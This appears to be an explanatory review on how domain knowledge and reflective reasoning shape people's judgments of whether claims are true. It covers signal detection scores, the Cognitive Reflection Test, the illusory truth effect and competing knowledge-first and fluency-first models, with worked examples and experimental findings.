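# Domain knowledge and reasoning ability in judging whether claims are true

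## What truth discernment is and how it is measured

Truth discernment is how well a person separates true claims from false ones. Psychologists usually study it by showing people a mix of true and false statements, such as news headlines, remarks by politicians or claims about vaccines, and asking them to judge each one. People may do well because they know the subject, because they think carefully, or both. The difference matters most for technical claims, which only specialist knowledge can settle. Most people who encounter such a claim, whether from a doctor, an advertisement or an AI system, lack that knowledge and have to rely on careful thinking alone.

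Domain knowledge is knowledge of the facts and methods of the subject that a claim is about. For example, a cryptographer immediately rejects the false claim that a 128-bit encryption key is twice as hard to guess as a 64-bit key, because she knows that a key is a string of ones and zeros and that each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The 64 extra bits make the key 2^64 times as hard to guess, which is roughly 18 billion billion times.

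A lawyer who has never studied encryption reads the same claim. She has reasoning ability, a general skill in drawing and checking inferences on any subject. At first the claim sounds right to her, because doubling the length seems like it should double the difficulty. Then she thinks that impression over, which psychologists call reflection or analytic thinking, and remembers that adding one wheel to a combination lock multiplies the combinations by ten. If keys work like locks, the claim must be far off, but she doesn't know whether they do. She has a good reason to doubt the claim but can't decide whether it is true. To settle it, she needs one fact from the cryptographer that she can't work out by thinking longer.

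A hurried reader who lacks both domain knowledge and reasoning ability accepts a claim partly because of its fluency, the ease of reading that people take as a sign of truth.

But we can learn little about a person from one verdict. Someone who disbelieves everything he reads about computers would also have correctly rejected this claim.

### Discernment and overall belief

Researchers therefore collect many verdicts from each person and sort them. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) applies a scheme with four categories to misinformation. A hit is a true claim called true, a false alarm is a false claim called true, a miss is a true claim called false, and a correct rejection is a false claim called false. The hit rate is the share of true claims that a person calls true, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims that the person calls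 true. These two rates are enough because the remaining true claims are misses and the remaining false claims are correct rejections.

Two scores follow from them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first score, d′ ("d-prime"), measures truth discernment. It is 0 when a person calls false claims true just as often as true ones, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The second score, c, measures how reluctant the person is to call anything true. Its opposite is overall belief, the tendency to call claims true whether or not they are. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (Perez Santangelo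 and Solovey, 2023) defines overall belief as −c.

Suppose a reader calls 70% of true claims true and 40% of false claims true. Since z(0.70) is about 0.524 and z(0.40) is about −0.253, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and c is −(0.524 − 0.253)/2, or about −0.14. This reader has some ability to tell true claims from false ones and leans slightly towards calling claims true.

Now compare her with other readers who judge the same list of 20 true and 20 false claims.

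| Reader | True claims called true | False claims called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader above | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| A wary reader | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| A reader who doubts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.96 |
| A reader who believes everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.96 |
| A well-informed reader | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |

The wary reader and the first reader have the same d′, so they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones. The wary reader accepts fewer false claims (15% against 40%) but rejects 60% of the true ones, twice as many as the first reader. The reader who doubts everything accepts no false claims but has no discernment, because he rejects every true claim too. The well-informed reader is a better judge than the wary one, accepting most of the true claims and no more of the false ones.

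The two extreme readers' rates need a small adjustment because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. Hubeny and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims used to calculate that rate. With 20 claims, a rate of 0 becomes 0.025.

A simple percentage of correct answers would hide much of this. On a list of 20 true and 80 false claims, the reader who calls every claim false scores 80%. *Deceptively simple*, an article about lie detection, describes the opposite case, in which someone inclined to believe people looks like a skilled judge of honesty whenever most of the messages are honest. Using equal numbers of true and false claims removes most of the distortion, but not all. In the table, the first reader gets 65% right and the wary reader 62.5%, only because they differ in how readily they call a claim true.

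The formulas come from signal detection theory, which, according to *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, began in the psychology of the senses, where the task was to tell a signal from noise. Applied to claims, the theory assumes that each statement gives the reader an impression of how true it seems. True statements give a stronger impression on average than false ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reader sets a threshold and calls every statement above it true. The distance between the two averages is d′, and c is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Both measures assume that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If they do not, a change of threshold can look like a change in discernment.

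Both scores can vary with the claims a person is judging. A person can set a lower bar for welcome claims than for unwelcome ones, so Hubeny and colleagues also compute c separately for statements that suit a person's views and statements that do not. d′ measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones on a particular list. The cryptographer may have a very high d′ on encryption but do no better than the lawyer on vaccines.

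### Tests of reflection, numeracy and knowledge

To explain why one person's d′ is higher than another's, researchers need separate measures of how people think and what they know. The usual measure of reflection is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05.

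In another puzzle, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48, and people must work out when they covered half of it. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. The score is the number of puzzles a person gets right. Frederick calls the puzzles easy in the sense that anyone can follow the solution when it is explained. To solve them, though, people have to doubt their first answer without being prompted. Some later versions avoid numbers. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training in spotting clickbait, uses one such item from Thomson and Oppenheimer, in which people must say what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, though many people initially think it is first.

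Need for cognition is how much a person likes effortful thinking, and psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), the psychologists Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements for the original version and kept the 34 that best distinguished university teachers from assembly-line workers. An 18-statement version later became common, and Coelho and colleagues cut it to six. People rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale. One statement expresses a preference for difficult, important intellectual tasks over tasks that need little thought. Because the questionnaire measures preference and the CRT measures performance, a person can easily score high on one and low on the other.

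Numeracy is skill with numbers, proportions and chances. *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* gives a typical question: if the chance of getting a disease is 10%, how many people out of 1,000 should get it? The answer is 100, and the question is not designed to mislead.

Domain knowledge has to be measured with a separate test for each subject. Some of these tests ask people to judge whether statements are true or false. *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* does this for learning, memory and the brain, and uses signal detection to separate knowledge from a tendency to answer "true". A test of this kind is already a test of truth discernment, so if its statements closely resemble the claims that people judge afterwards, the two scores are almost certain to be strongly related. A knowledge test is more useful for explaining discernment if it asks about other facts in the same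 field. Asking people how much they think they know measures their confidence rather than their knowledge.

Knowledge of a subject also differs from knowledge of how news and sources work. Without learning anything about encryption, the lawyer might reject the claim about keys because she found it in an advertisement from a company with a record of false statements, or accept it because she found it in a respected newspaper. Her discernment would depend on the quality of the cues around the claim, and she would lose it if she saw the claim alone. Perez Santangelo and Solovey left the names of media outlets off the statements in their experiment because a reader who recognises a reliable outlet can often guess the verdict without considering the claim. Studies that show whole news posts, with the outlet's name and logo, measure both kinds of knowledge together.

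### Why knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate

The CRT and numeracy scales overlap because the CRT also requires arithmetic. A person with weak arithmetic can work at the bat-and-ball puzzle for five minutes and still get it wrong, while a person with strong arithmetic may get it right in seconds without a second thought. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, warn that the test can therefore lead researchers to mistake a lack of skill for lazy thinking. They suggest that some people are closer to "cognitive wastrels", who put a lot of effort into the wrong method. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* likewise divides success on the CRT into two abilities, checking a first answer and calculating a better one. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* combines the two measures, adding three CRT items to an 11-question numeracy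 scale to make it harder.

Critics argued that the CRT is only a maths test. Two of them, Attali and Bar-Hillel, then examined the question with Frederick and others in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), which used two methods to isolate reflection. One was to write puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer but need little or no mathematics. The other was to tell people which CRT items they had missed and let them try again. Those who then got the answer right knew enough arithmetic but had not stopped to check, while those who failed again probably lacked the arithmetic. The former opponents agreed that the CRT measures reflection as well as mathematical ability, but a person's score alone is still not enough to tell which of the two they lacked.

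A second difficulty is that people who like to think things over also tend to read more and know more. Stupple and colleagues list scientific understanding among the things associated with high CRT scores. If reflective people also judge claims well, it may be because of what they have already learned rather than any thinking they do on the spot. Researchers can measure both reflection and knowledge in the same people and compare those with equal knowledge scores. But a ten-question test measures only part of what a person knows, and some of the effect of the unmeasured knowledge can appear in the statistics as an effect of reflection.

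The most serious problem is that much of what looks like reasoning ability is learned. The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the term "mindware", which comes from the cognitive scientist David Perkins, for the rules, procedures, strategies and knowledge that people can retrieve from memory to solve a problem (quoted in *Mindware*). Examples include probability, logic and the habit of looking for a control group. The lawyer relied on mindware when she thought about the combination lock, because she had learned that possibilities multiply. Without that knowledge, pausing to reflect would not have helped her.

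Stanovich (2020), in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, describes a continuum of how well a person has learned the relevant rule. At one end, the person has never learned it. Nothing in memory contradicts the tempting answer, so there is no conflict to notice, and intelligence and effort can't help. Further along, the person knows the rule but has to notice that it applies, hold back the first answer and work out a better one, so the outcome depends on reflection. At the far end, long practice has made the rule automatic and the right answer comes first. The cryptographer, who rejected the claim about keys without reflecting at all, is at this end, though it is easy to mistake a quick, correct verdict like hers for the result of careful thought. Stanovich concludes that knowledge and processing are extremely hard to analyse separately in problems of this kind, and suggests that knowing a rule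 well and noticing that it applies may even be a single process.

Reasoning ability and domain knowledge can still be distinguished in practice by how widely a piece of learning applies. The rule that possibilities multiply helps with locks, lottery tickets and genetics, so it counts as part of reasoning ability even though people have to learn it. Knowing what a bit does in an encryption key applies more narrowly, so it counts as domain knowledge.

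Researchers can also check whether a person has the necessary knowledge before they blame an error on a failure to reflect. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, gives people neutral problems, which need the same rule as the tricky ones but suggest no tempting wrong answer. To check a technical claim in the same way, a researcher can ask someone what one more bit does to the number of possible keys. If the person answers correctly but still accepts that a 128-bit key is twice as hard to guess as a 64-bit key, they had the knowledge and did not use it.

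## How stored knowledge enters a judgment

The words of a claim act as a cue to memory. Someone who reads that a 128-bit key is twice as hard to guess as a 64-bit key may remember what a bit does, or an article about passwords, or nothing useful. If a relevant fact comes to mind, the reader compares it with the claim and answers "true" if they match and "false" if they conflict. If no relevant fact comes to mind, the claim may still seem true because it is easy to read or sounds familiar, which is the effect of fluency, and a reader without that impression can only guess.

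A fact in memory helps a reader judge a claim only if the reader retrieves it at the right moment. People sometimes accept a claim that contradicts something they know, which psychologists call knowledge neglect.

### Why false claims are harder to check

Confirming a true claim is usually easier than refuting a false one, even when both depend on the same fact. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) gives two reasons, one of which is that a cue works better the more it overlaps with the stored memory. Suppose someone has learned that many desert animals are nocturnal and sleep during the day. A statement of this fact closely resembles the memory and tends to bring it back. A statement that these animals are nocturnal and sleep during the night resembles the memory less, so it is less likely to bring it back.

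The other reason is that, after retrieving the memory, the reader still has to notice that sleeping at night is incompatible with sleeping by day. People make more mistakes when detecting a conflict than when recognising a match.

Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, used three experiments with German speakers to estimate how often people retrieve relevant knowledge when they judge trivia statements. Most people in an earlier study had judged these statements correctly. Participants retrieved the knowledge for an estimated 57 to 63% of the true statements but only 43 to 50% of the false ones. These estimates depend on a model in which people consult their knowledge before they rely on fluency, an assumption that researchers dispute.

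The gap also depends on how plausible the false claim is. Schmidt and Heck point out that people easily reject the statement that the Mediterranean is the largest ocean on Earth, but would make more mistakes if it named the Atlantic. For the same reason, a false technical claim that differs from the truth by one plausible word or number is probably hard to catch, even for readers who once learned the correct version.

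### Repetition and knowledge neglect

Researchers usually study fluency by repeating statements, because a statement is easier to process the second time. People tend to believe a repeated statement more than a new one, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated it in 1977 by asking people to rate trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Repeated statements gained credibility whether or not they were true. In most later experiments, which are quicker, people first rate how interesting some statements are, and later judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones.

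Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about half that size for news headlines, and much smaller when people had judged a statement's truth on first reading. It did not differ reliably between true and false statements. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that the effect can still be present after a month.

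*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with students that tested whether repeating a claim makes it more believable only to people who don't know the answer. Most researchers had assumed so for decades. They reasoned that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean will not believe that the Atlantic is, however often they read it.

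Researchers used earlier surveys of general knowledge to choose statements that people were likely or unlikely to know. At the end of the first experiment, they also tested what each participant actually knew. Repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

The second experiment asked for simple true-or-false answers. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalysed the data from 39 of the participants, describes the design. Each person judged 176 statements. Half were true, half were likely to be known, and half had appeared earlier in the session, which made eight kinds of statement with 22 of each. One false statement that few people were likely to know gave Billy the Kid's last name as Garrett.

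In Schmidt and Heck's later experiments, repetition led all six groups of participants, two per experiment, to accept more statements that most people know are false. The increase ranged from 4 to 15 percentage points. In one group, for example, people called 15% of the statements true when they were new and 25% when they were repeated. Every group still rejected most of these statements.

Knowledge neglect could happen in two ways. A person might search memory for the fact and fail to find it, although they would recognise it later in a test. Or the claim might feel so familiar that the person accepts it without using the fact.

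### Two models of knowledge and fluency

Fazio and colleagues turned these possibilities into two models. Both are multinomial processing trees, which split an answer into a series of steps and give each step a probability. They use the same three probabilities:

- K is the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, which always leads to the correct answer.
- F is the chance of relying on fluency, which always leads to the answer "true".
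- G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor fluency has decided the matter.

The models differ only in the order of the steps. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to fluency only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, a person who relies on fluency answers "true" immediately, and knowledge matters only for the remaining claims. The chance of answering "true" to a false claim is therefore:

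Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose K is 0.6, F is 0.2 and G is 0.5. If knowledge comes first, a person fails to retrieve the fact 40% of the time. In those cases the chance of answering "true" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, so the person accepts 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of false claims. If fluency comes first, the person accepts 20% of false claims immediately. The person also accepts another 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%, by not relying on fluency, retrieving nothing and guessing "true", for a total of 36%. The 12-point difference is F × K, the share of false claims that the person could have rejected from memory but accepted because they were fluent.

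Under both models, a person has an 84% chance of accepting a true claim. They reject it only if they retrieve nothing, do not rely on fluency and guess "false". The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%, whatever the order of the steps. Researchers who want to know which model is right therefore have to look mainly at false claims.

Suppose that repeating a claim raises F from 0 to 0.2 and leaves K and G unchanged.

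| Claim and model | True claims called true | False claims called true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim, either model | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Repeated claim, knowledge first | 84% | 24% | 60 points |
| Repeated claim, fluency first | 84% | 36% | 48 points |

The last column is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, a measure of truth discernment that is simpler than d′ and suits these models better. It equals K in the knowledge-first model and K(1 − F) in the fluency-first model. Repetition raises overall belief in both models, but it reduces discernment only in the fluency-first model, because there it makes people use their knowledge less often.

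If K is 0, discernment is zero in both models. With the same F and G as before, a person who can retrieve nothing judges 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false claims to be true. Making the claims less fluent or the person more suspicious would lower both percentages equally, so the person would believe fewer claims but be no better at telling true from false.

This result assumes that F is the same for true and false claims, which is reasonable in an experiment that repeats equal numbers of each. In everyday life, people probably hear a true statement more often than any particular false version of it, as Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) note in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. Fluency can then give someone without knowledge a little discernment. Where people keep repeating a falsehood, as they may on social media, fluency can instead make discernment negative.

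Both models also leave out inference from related knowledge. The lawyer in the earlier example couldn't retrieve the effect of an extra bit, but she had a good reason to doubt the claim because she knew how combination locks work. Counting her inference as part of K wouldn't fix this, because K always leads to the correct answer and an analogy can mislead. The omission matters little for trivia, since no one can work out Billy the Kid's last name from general principles. It matters more for technical claims, which often relate to things a non-specialist knows.

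### Whether knowledge or fluency comes first

In Fazio and colleagues' second experiment, the fluency-first model fitted the answers well and the knowledge-first model did not. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge available.

Shechter and Klauer reopened the question in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in December 2025, reporting two flaws in the original knowledge-first model. The first was that researchers could not determine F and G separately from the data. When retrieval fails, either fluency or a guess can produce the answer "true", and only their combined effect is observable. A 60% chance of answering "true" could mean that F is 0.2 and G is 0.5, or that F is 0.5 and G is 0.2. Shechter and Klauer merged F and G into one value and added another for the boost from repetition.

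The more important flaw was that the model used the same probability of retrieving knowledge, K, for true and false claims. If people retrieve their knowledge less often for false claims, they judge more of those claims by fluency, even when they rely on fluency only after retrieval fails. Repetition will then raise belief in false claims more than in true ones. The same pattern would appear if fluency overrode knowledge, so an analysis that ignores the difference in retrieval can easily favour the wrong model.

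The original data are consistent with this interpretation. Schmidt and Heck refitted a knowledge-first model to them with separate values of K for true and false statements, and it fitted well. For the statements that people were likely to know, K was 0.68 for true statements and 0.26 for false ones, though both estimates are uncertain because the experiment was small. With these values, if repetition made people 10 percentage points more likely to answer "true" whenever they retrieved nothing, belief in the true statements would rise by about 3 points and belief in the false ones by about 7, without fluency ever overriding a retrieved fact.

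Shechter and Klauer also questioned whether participants in the 2015 study knew as much as it seemed. The knowledge test showed the right answer beside the wrong one, which gave people a much better cue than they had when judging a false statement alone. They could pass the test even if they had failed to retrieve the fact earlier. The general-knowledge surveys also used a lenient standard, counting a false statement as known if 60% of the people surveyed had responded to it correctly.

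When they fitted the repaired model to seven existing data sets from six papers, neither order fitted clearly better overall. A study of children favoured fluency first, while a study with statements at five levels of plausibility favoured knowledge first. So they ran two new experiments, with 324 participants in total, in conditions where the models' predictions should differ more.

The first used false statements so implausible that almost anyone could reject them. If fluency comes first, repetition should make these statements considerably more believable, but if knowledge comes first, it should have little effect. The 198 participants rated 60 statements for interest and then judged 120, half of them repeated. There were equal numbers of true, plausible false and implausible false statements. The effect of repetition was small for implausible statements (0.17 standard deviations) and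 larger for plausible false statements (0.25) and true ones (0.37). The repaired knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when Shechter and Klauer allowed repetition to add less fluency to implausible statements than to the others.

In the second experiment, 126 students at the University of Freiburg read a sentence before judging each statement. Some sentences helped them retrieve the relevant knowledge. For example, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before judging whether a helicopter or a glider is an airplane without an engine. Other students judged the same statement after reading a sentence about an unrelated subject. The helpful sentences made students much better at telling true statements from false ones.

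The second experiment is weaker evidence that knowledge comes first. The knowledge-first model fitted better than the fluency-first model, but a statistical test rejected both. Helpful sentences did not reduce the effect of repetition, although easier access to knowledge should have made people rely less on fluency. Repetition also affected true statements more than false ones, the opposite of what both models predicted. Shechter and Klauer attribute the fluency-first model's worse fit to its more extreme prediction. Because neither model described the experiment well, the knowledge-first model's better fit isn't strong support for it.

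Three experiments that Schmidt and Heck published a month later tentatively support the opposite conclusion. Before judging ordinary trivia statements, some of the 618 participants heard that most were true and others that most were false. This information should change how people guess but not what they know, so it added a pattern that the models had to explain.

Both models fitted the first experiment. In the second, the original knowledge-first model failed. The fluency-first model did best when Schmidt and Heck pooled everyone's answers, but the repaired knowledge-first model did best when they allowed for differences between people. In the third, which offered larger rewards for correct answers, the fluency-first model did best in both analyses, but the researchers could not reject the repaired knowledge-first model at the threshold they had set.

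They also found a problem with F. In the third experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.08 among people who expected mostly false statements and 0.26 among people who expected mostly true ones. That expectation seems unlikely to change how easy a statement is to read, so F may partly measure how willing people are to trust a statement they recognise. Repetition may also work by strengthening the links between ideas in memory, so that a repeated claim seems to fit together better. Ye and colleagues treat this as an alternative to the fluency explanation, though both could be true.

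The kind of claim may account for much of the disagreement. Shechter and Klauer's best evidence comes from blatant falsehoods, whereas Schmidt and Heck used trivia that most people, but not everyone, could judge correctly. Knowledge probably comes first when it is certain and comes to mind immediately, as it does for the cryptographer who reads about key lengths. When people know a fact less securely, the experiments don't settle whether they failed to retrieve it or accepted a familiar claim without using it. The answer may also vary between people. Schmidt and Heck cite a 2017 study in which older adults relied more on their knowledge than younger adults did and were better at resisting repeated claims they knew to be false.

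### Whether cognitive ability protects people from repetition

Repetition might sway people who reason well either less or more than it sways others. It might sway them more because a person with a better memory may take in more on first reading, which would make the statement feel even more familiar the second time. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020) tested both possibilities in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, using seven studies with 2,196 participants.

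Three of the studies measured cognitive ability. In one, students had 12 minutes to work on 45 problems, which included deductive, spatial and numerical reasoning. In the other two, people took a vocabulary test in which they matched 50 words to four pictures. Participants also judged whether trivia statements were true, such as the false claim that Othello was Verdi's last opera. In the first study, students called 64% of the repeated statements true, compared with 42% of the new ones.

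People who scored high on cognitive ability were as susceptible to the effect of repetition as everyone else. The combined results of the three studies were about 21 times as likely if cognitive ability had no relation to the effect as if it had one. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which three of the seven studies included, did not predict the effect either, although the evidence for no relation was weaker, at about 8 to 1.

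Few people know the order of Verdi's operas, so K was probably close to zero for most of these statements. The studies therefore mainly show that intelligent people rely on fluency as much as others do when they don't know the relevant fact, not that intelligence is useless for judging claims. De keersmaecker and colleagues compared belief in repeated and new statements, and a person can be susceptible to repetition but still good at telling true statements from false ones. Professional fact-checkers may be an example, since Zajdler and Schnuerch cite research in which fact-checkers also believed claims more after repetition.

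Zajdler and Schnuerch also warn that such studies can miss real differences between people, because they measure each person's susceptibility imprecisely. They give a formula for the reliability of the measurement, which is the correlation we would expect between a person's scores if everyone took the test twice:

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Here L is the number of repeated statements each person judges, with an equal number of new ones. The signal-to-noise ratio, γ, is the size of the real differences between people relative to the random variation in one person's answers. In all three studies of cognitive ability, L was only 10. If γ were 0.3, for example, the reliability would be 0.31, and raising it to 0.73 would take 60 repeated and 60 new statements. Zajdler and Schnuerch take the formula from earlier work by Rouder and colleagues. It assumes a model suited to rating scales, so it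 is only a rough guide for studies with true-or-false answers.

Low reliability makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Recruiting more participants doesn't correct this, and can make researchers more confident in an estimate that is too low. De keersmaecker and colleagues' results make it unlikely that cognitive ability strongly protects people against the effect of repetition, but it could still protect them a little.

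## What reflection adds and what it needs

People can have the right fact in memory and still misjudge a claim, and the obvious remedy is to think again. Reflection on a claim has four steps: the claim makes a first impression, the person senses that something conflicts with it, they search for reasons, and they keep or replace their first answer. Every step depends on memory, but the first depends on it much less than the others.

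### From a first impression to a revised answer

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, explain how people come to doubt a first answer. In one example, researchers test 995 nurses and 5 doctors and pick one, Paul, at random. Paul is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and puts a lot of time into his career. The description makes people think of a doctor. The proportions suggest he is a nurse, but that answer usually comes to mind more slowly. People who don't notice that the two answers conflict give the first one with little further thought. Those who notice think harder, but they may spend the effort justifying "doctor" instead of reconsidering it.

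Most people say that Paul is a doctor. They take longer to say so than when the group has 995 doctors and 5 nurses, which suggests that many sense the conflict without acting on it. Others miss it. Pennycook and colleagues cite an experiment with a different problem, in which 44% of participants were at least as confident when they gave the tempting wrong answer as when they answered a straightforward version.

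The problem about Paul gives the reader both pieces of conflicting information, so noticing the conflict takes little more than a sense of proportion. The claim that a 128-bit key is twice as hard to guess as a 64-bit key seems plausible because the key is twice as long, and the reader has to remember something that contradicts it to notice a conflict.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, offers a simple formula for when people start to deliberate. Each answer that comes to mind has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how well the person has learned the association behind it. With I₁ and I₂ as the strengths of two competing answers, the person's uncertainty is:

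U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and three people read the claim about encryption keys.

| Reader | Strength of "true" | Strength of "false" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cryptographer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Rejects the claim immediately |
| The lawyer, who thinks of combination locks | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Stops to think |
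| A reader with no relevant memory | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | Accepts the claim immediately |

The third reader has the most to gain from thinking but feels little need to, because the claim sounds plausible and nothing competes with it. If the claim had made no impression on him, U would be 1 and he would start to deliberate, but he would have little knowledge to draw on.

The search for reasons also depends on what people have in memory. De Neys lists several things people do when they deliberate, such as holding back one of the answers, working through a procedure like long multiplication, or looking for an argument that supports what they already think. They must have learned the procedure, and the arguments come from what they remember. They stop when they feel sure enough, whether or not they are right. The lawyer might remember a salesman who promised that a longer key gives "double the protection",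 take this as confirmation and stop.

Reflecting from memory alone can also harden people's views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) studied opinions rather than judgments of truth, and found that people took more extreme positions after reflecting without guidance. Opinions shifted most, by 0.76 points on average, among people who searched for information while an AI system guided their reflection. The average shift was about 0.54 points among people who discussed the issue with others. People who choose to search may already be more willing to change their minds, but the result fits the idea that reflection changes opinions more when people have new information to consider.

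For the last step, the person needs a better answer to switch to. The lawyer has none, so she can only suspend judgment.

The evidence that stored rules help people notice conflicts is weaker than the theory suggests. Burič tested 196 people on Stanovich's proposal that the better someone has learned a rule, the more easily they detect that a tempting answer breaks it. People who could apply the relevant rule quickly to neutral problems did somewhat better on the tricky ones, with correlations of 0.19 for logic problems and 0.29 for problems like the one about Paul. But their speed with the rule was related to only one of the four measures of whether they had noticed a conflict. Burič suggests that a rule someone knows extremely well may produce the right answer so strongly that no conflict is left to notice, which would make reflection unnecessary.

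### Judging headlines quickly and then at leisure

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested what people gain from time to think. They showed 1,012 online participants 16 political headlines from social media, eight of them true, and asked whether each one accurately described something that had happened. About 600 participants judged every headline twice. They first had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid, which left them little capacity for anything else. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. The others judged each headline once, with no time limit or memory task.

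When people reconsidered the headlines, they believed fewer of the false ones and about as many of the true ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third. In a separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, time to reconsider made people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

The experiment also tested the theory that people use reflection to defend their political side. If they do, their second answers should have favoured headlines that suited their politics more strongly than their first answers did, but the bias was equal in both. The participants who judged without pressure even believed more of the true headlines that went against their politics than people did in their hurried answers, so reflection can lead people to accept a truth as well as to reject a falsehood.

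Other research supports the effect on discernment but not the drop in overall belief. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) compared people who had six seconds to judge each of 32 headlines with people who had no time limit. The hurried group was worse at telling true headlines from false ones but no more likely to call headlines true.

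These experiments show that time helps, but not what people used it for. Seven seconds was the average reading time in a pre-test, so some of Bago and colleagues' participants may not have finished a headline before they first answered. Others probably used the extra time to recall what they knew about the politicians involved. People with high CRT scores also judged the headlines better in their hurried answers, before they had much chance to reflect, although their advantage grew with time.

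### Rating truth at first sight

Testing whether reflection works without knowledge requires varying one and measuring the other in the same people. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh did this in four experiments on the illusory truth effect, reported in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020). One group first rated how interesting statements were, the usual task in such studies, while the other rated how true they were, which the researchers compare to acting as a fact checker. Everyone then judged the truth of a longer list of repeated and new statements. The analysis covered only the false statements, such as "The leopard is the fastest land animal."

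The first experiment had 103 participants and used falsehoods that many people could refute. Among participants who had rated how interesting the statements were, the average belief was 2.69 for new falsehoods and 2.85 for repeated ones, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Among those who had rated how true the statements were, repetition made no reliable difference.

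This could have happened without anyone using their knowledge. People spent longer on the truth ratings, 5.6 seconds per statement compared with 4.1, and the question about truth may have made them suspicious of everything. But extra time and general suspicion should also help with falsehoods that people can't refute. The later experiments therefore added statements about obscure facts, such as the claim that Tolstoy wrote *The Brothers Karamazov*.

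In the third experiment, which gave the clearest result, 68 students made their judgments and then took a multiple-choice quiz on the facts behind the falsehoods. The researchers counted a fact as known if the student picked the right answer, which happened for 44% of the questions.

| First rating | Falsehood contradicts | New | Repeated | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | A known fact | 2.66 | 2.95 | +0.29 |
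| Interest | An unknown fact | 3.93 | 4.07 | +0.14 |
| Truth | A known fact | 2.44 | 2.32 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Truth | An unknown fact | 3.87 | 4.02 | +0.15 |

After rating interest, students believed repeated falsehoods more, whether or not they knew the relevant fact. Rating truth first removed this effect for falsehoods that contradicted a known fact but did not reduce it for the others. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the benefit of rating truth first depends on knowledge, was significant (p = .006).

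The second experiment's results had been less clear. Its 99 students called each statement true or false, and the researchers used earlier surveys of other people to estimate what the students knew. The three-way interaction was not significant (p = .133). After interest ratings, repetition increased the share of falsehoods that students called true by 10 percentage points when the facts were well known and by 12 when they were obscure. After truth ratings, repetition reduced that share by 3 points for well-known facts and increased it by 5 for obscure ones. The accuracy focus seemed to help with obscure facts too, though not as much. Brashier and colleagues suggest that the surveys were too rough a guide to what each student knew. Some students may well have known some of the obscure facts.

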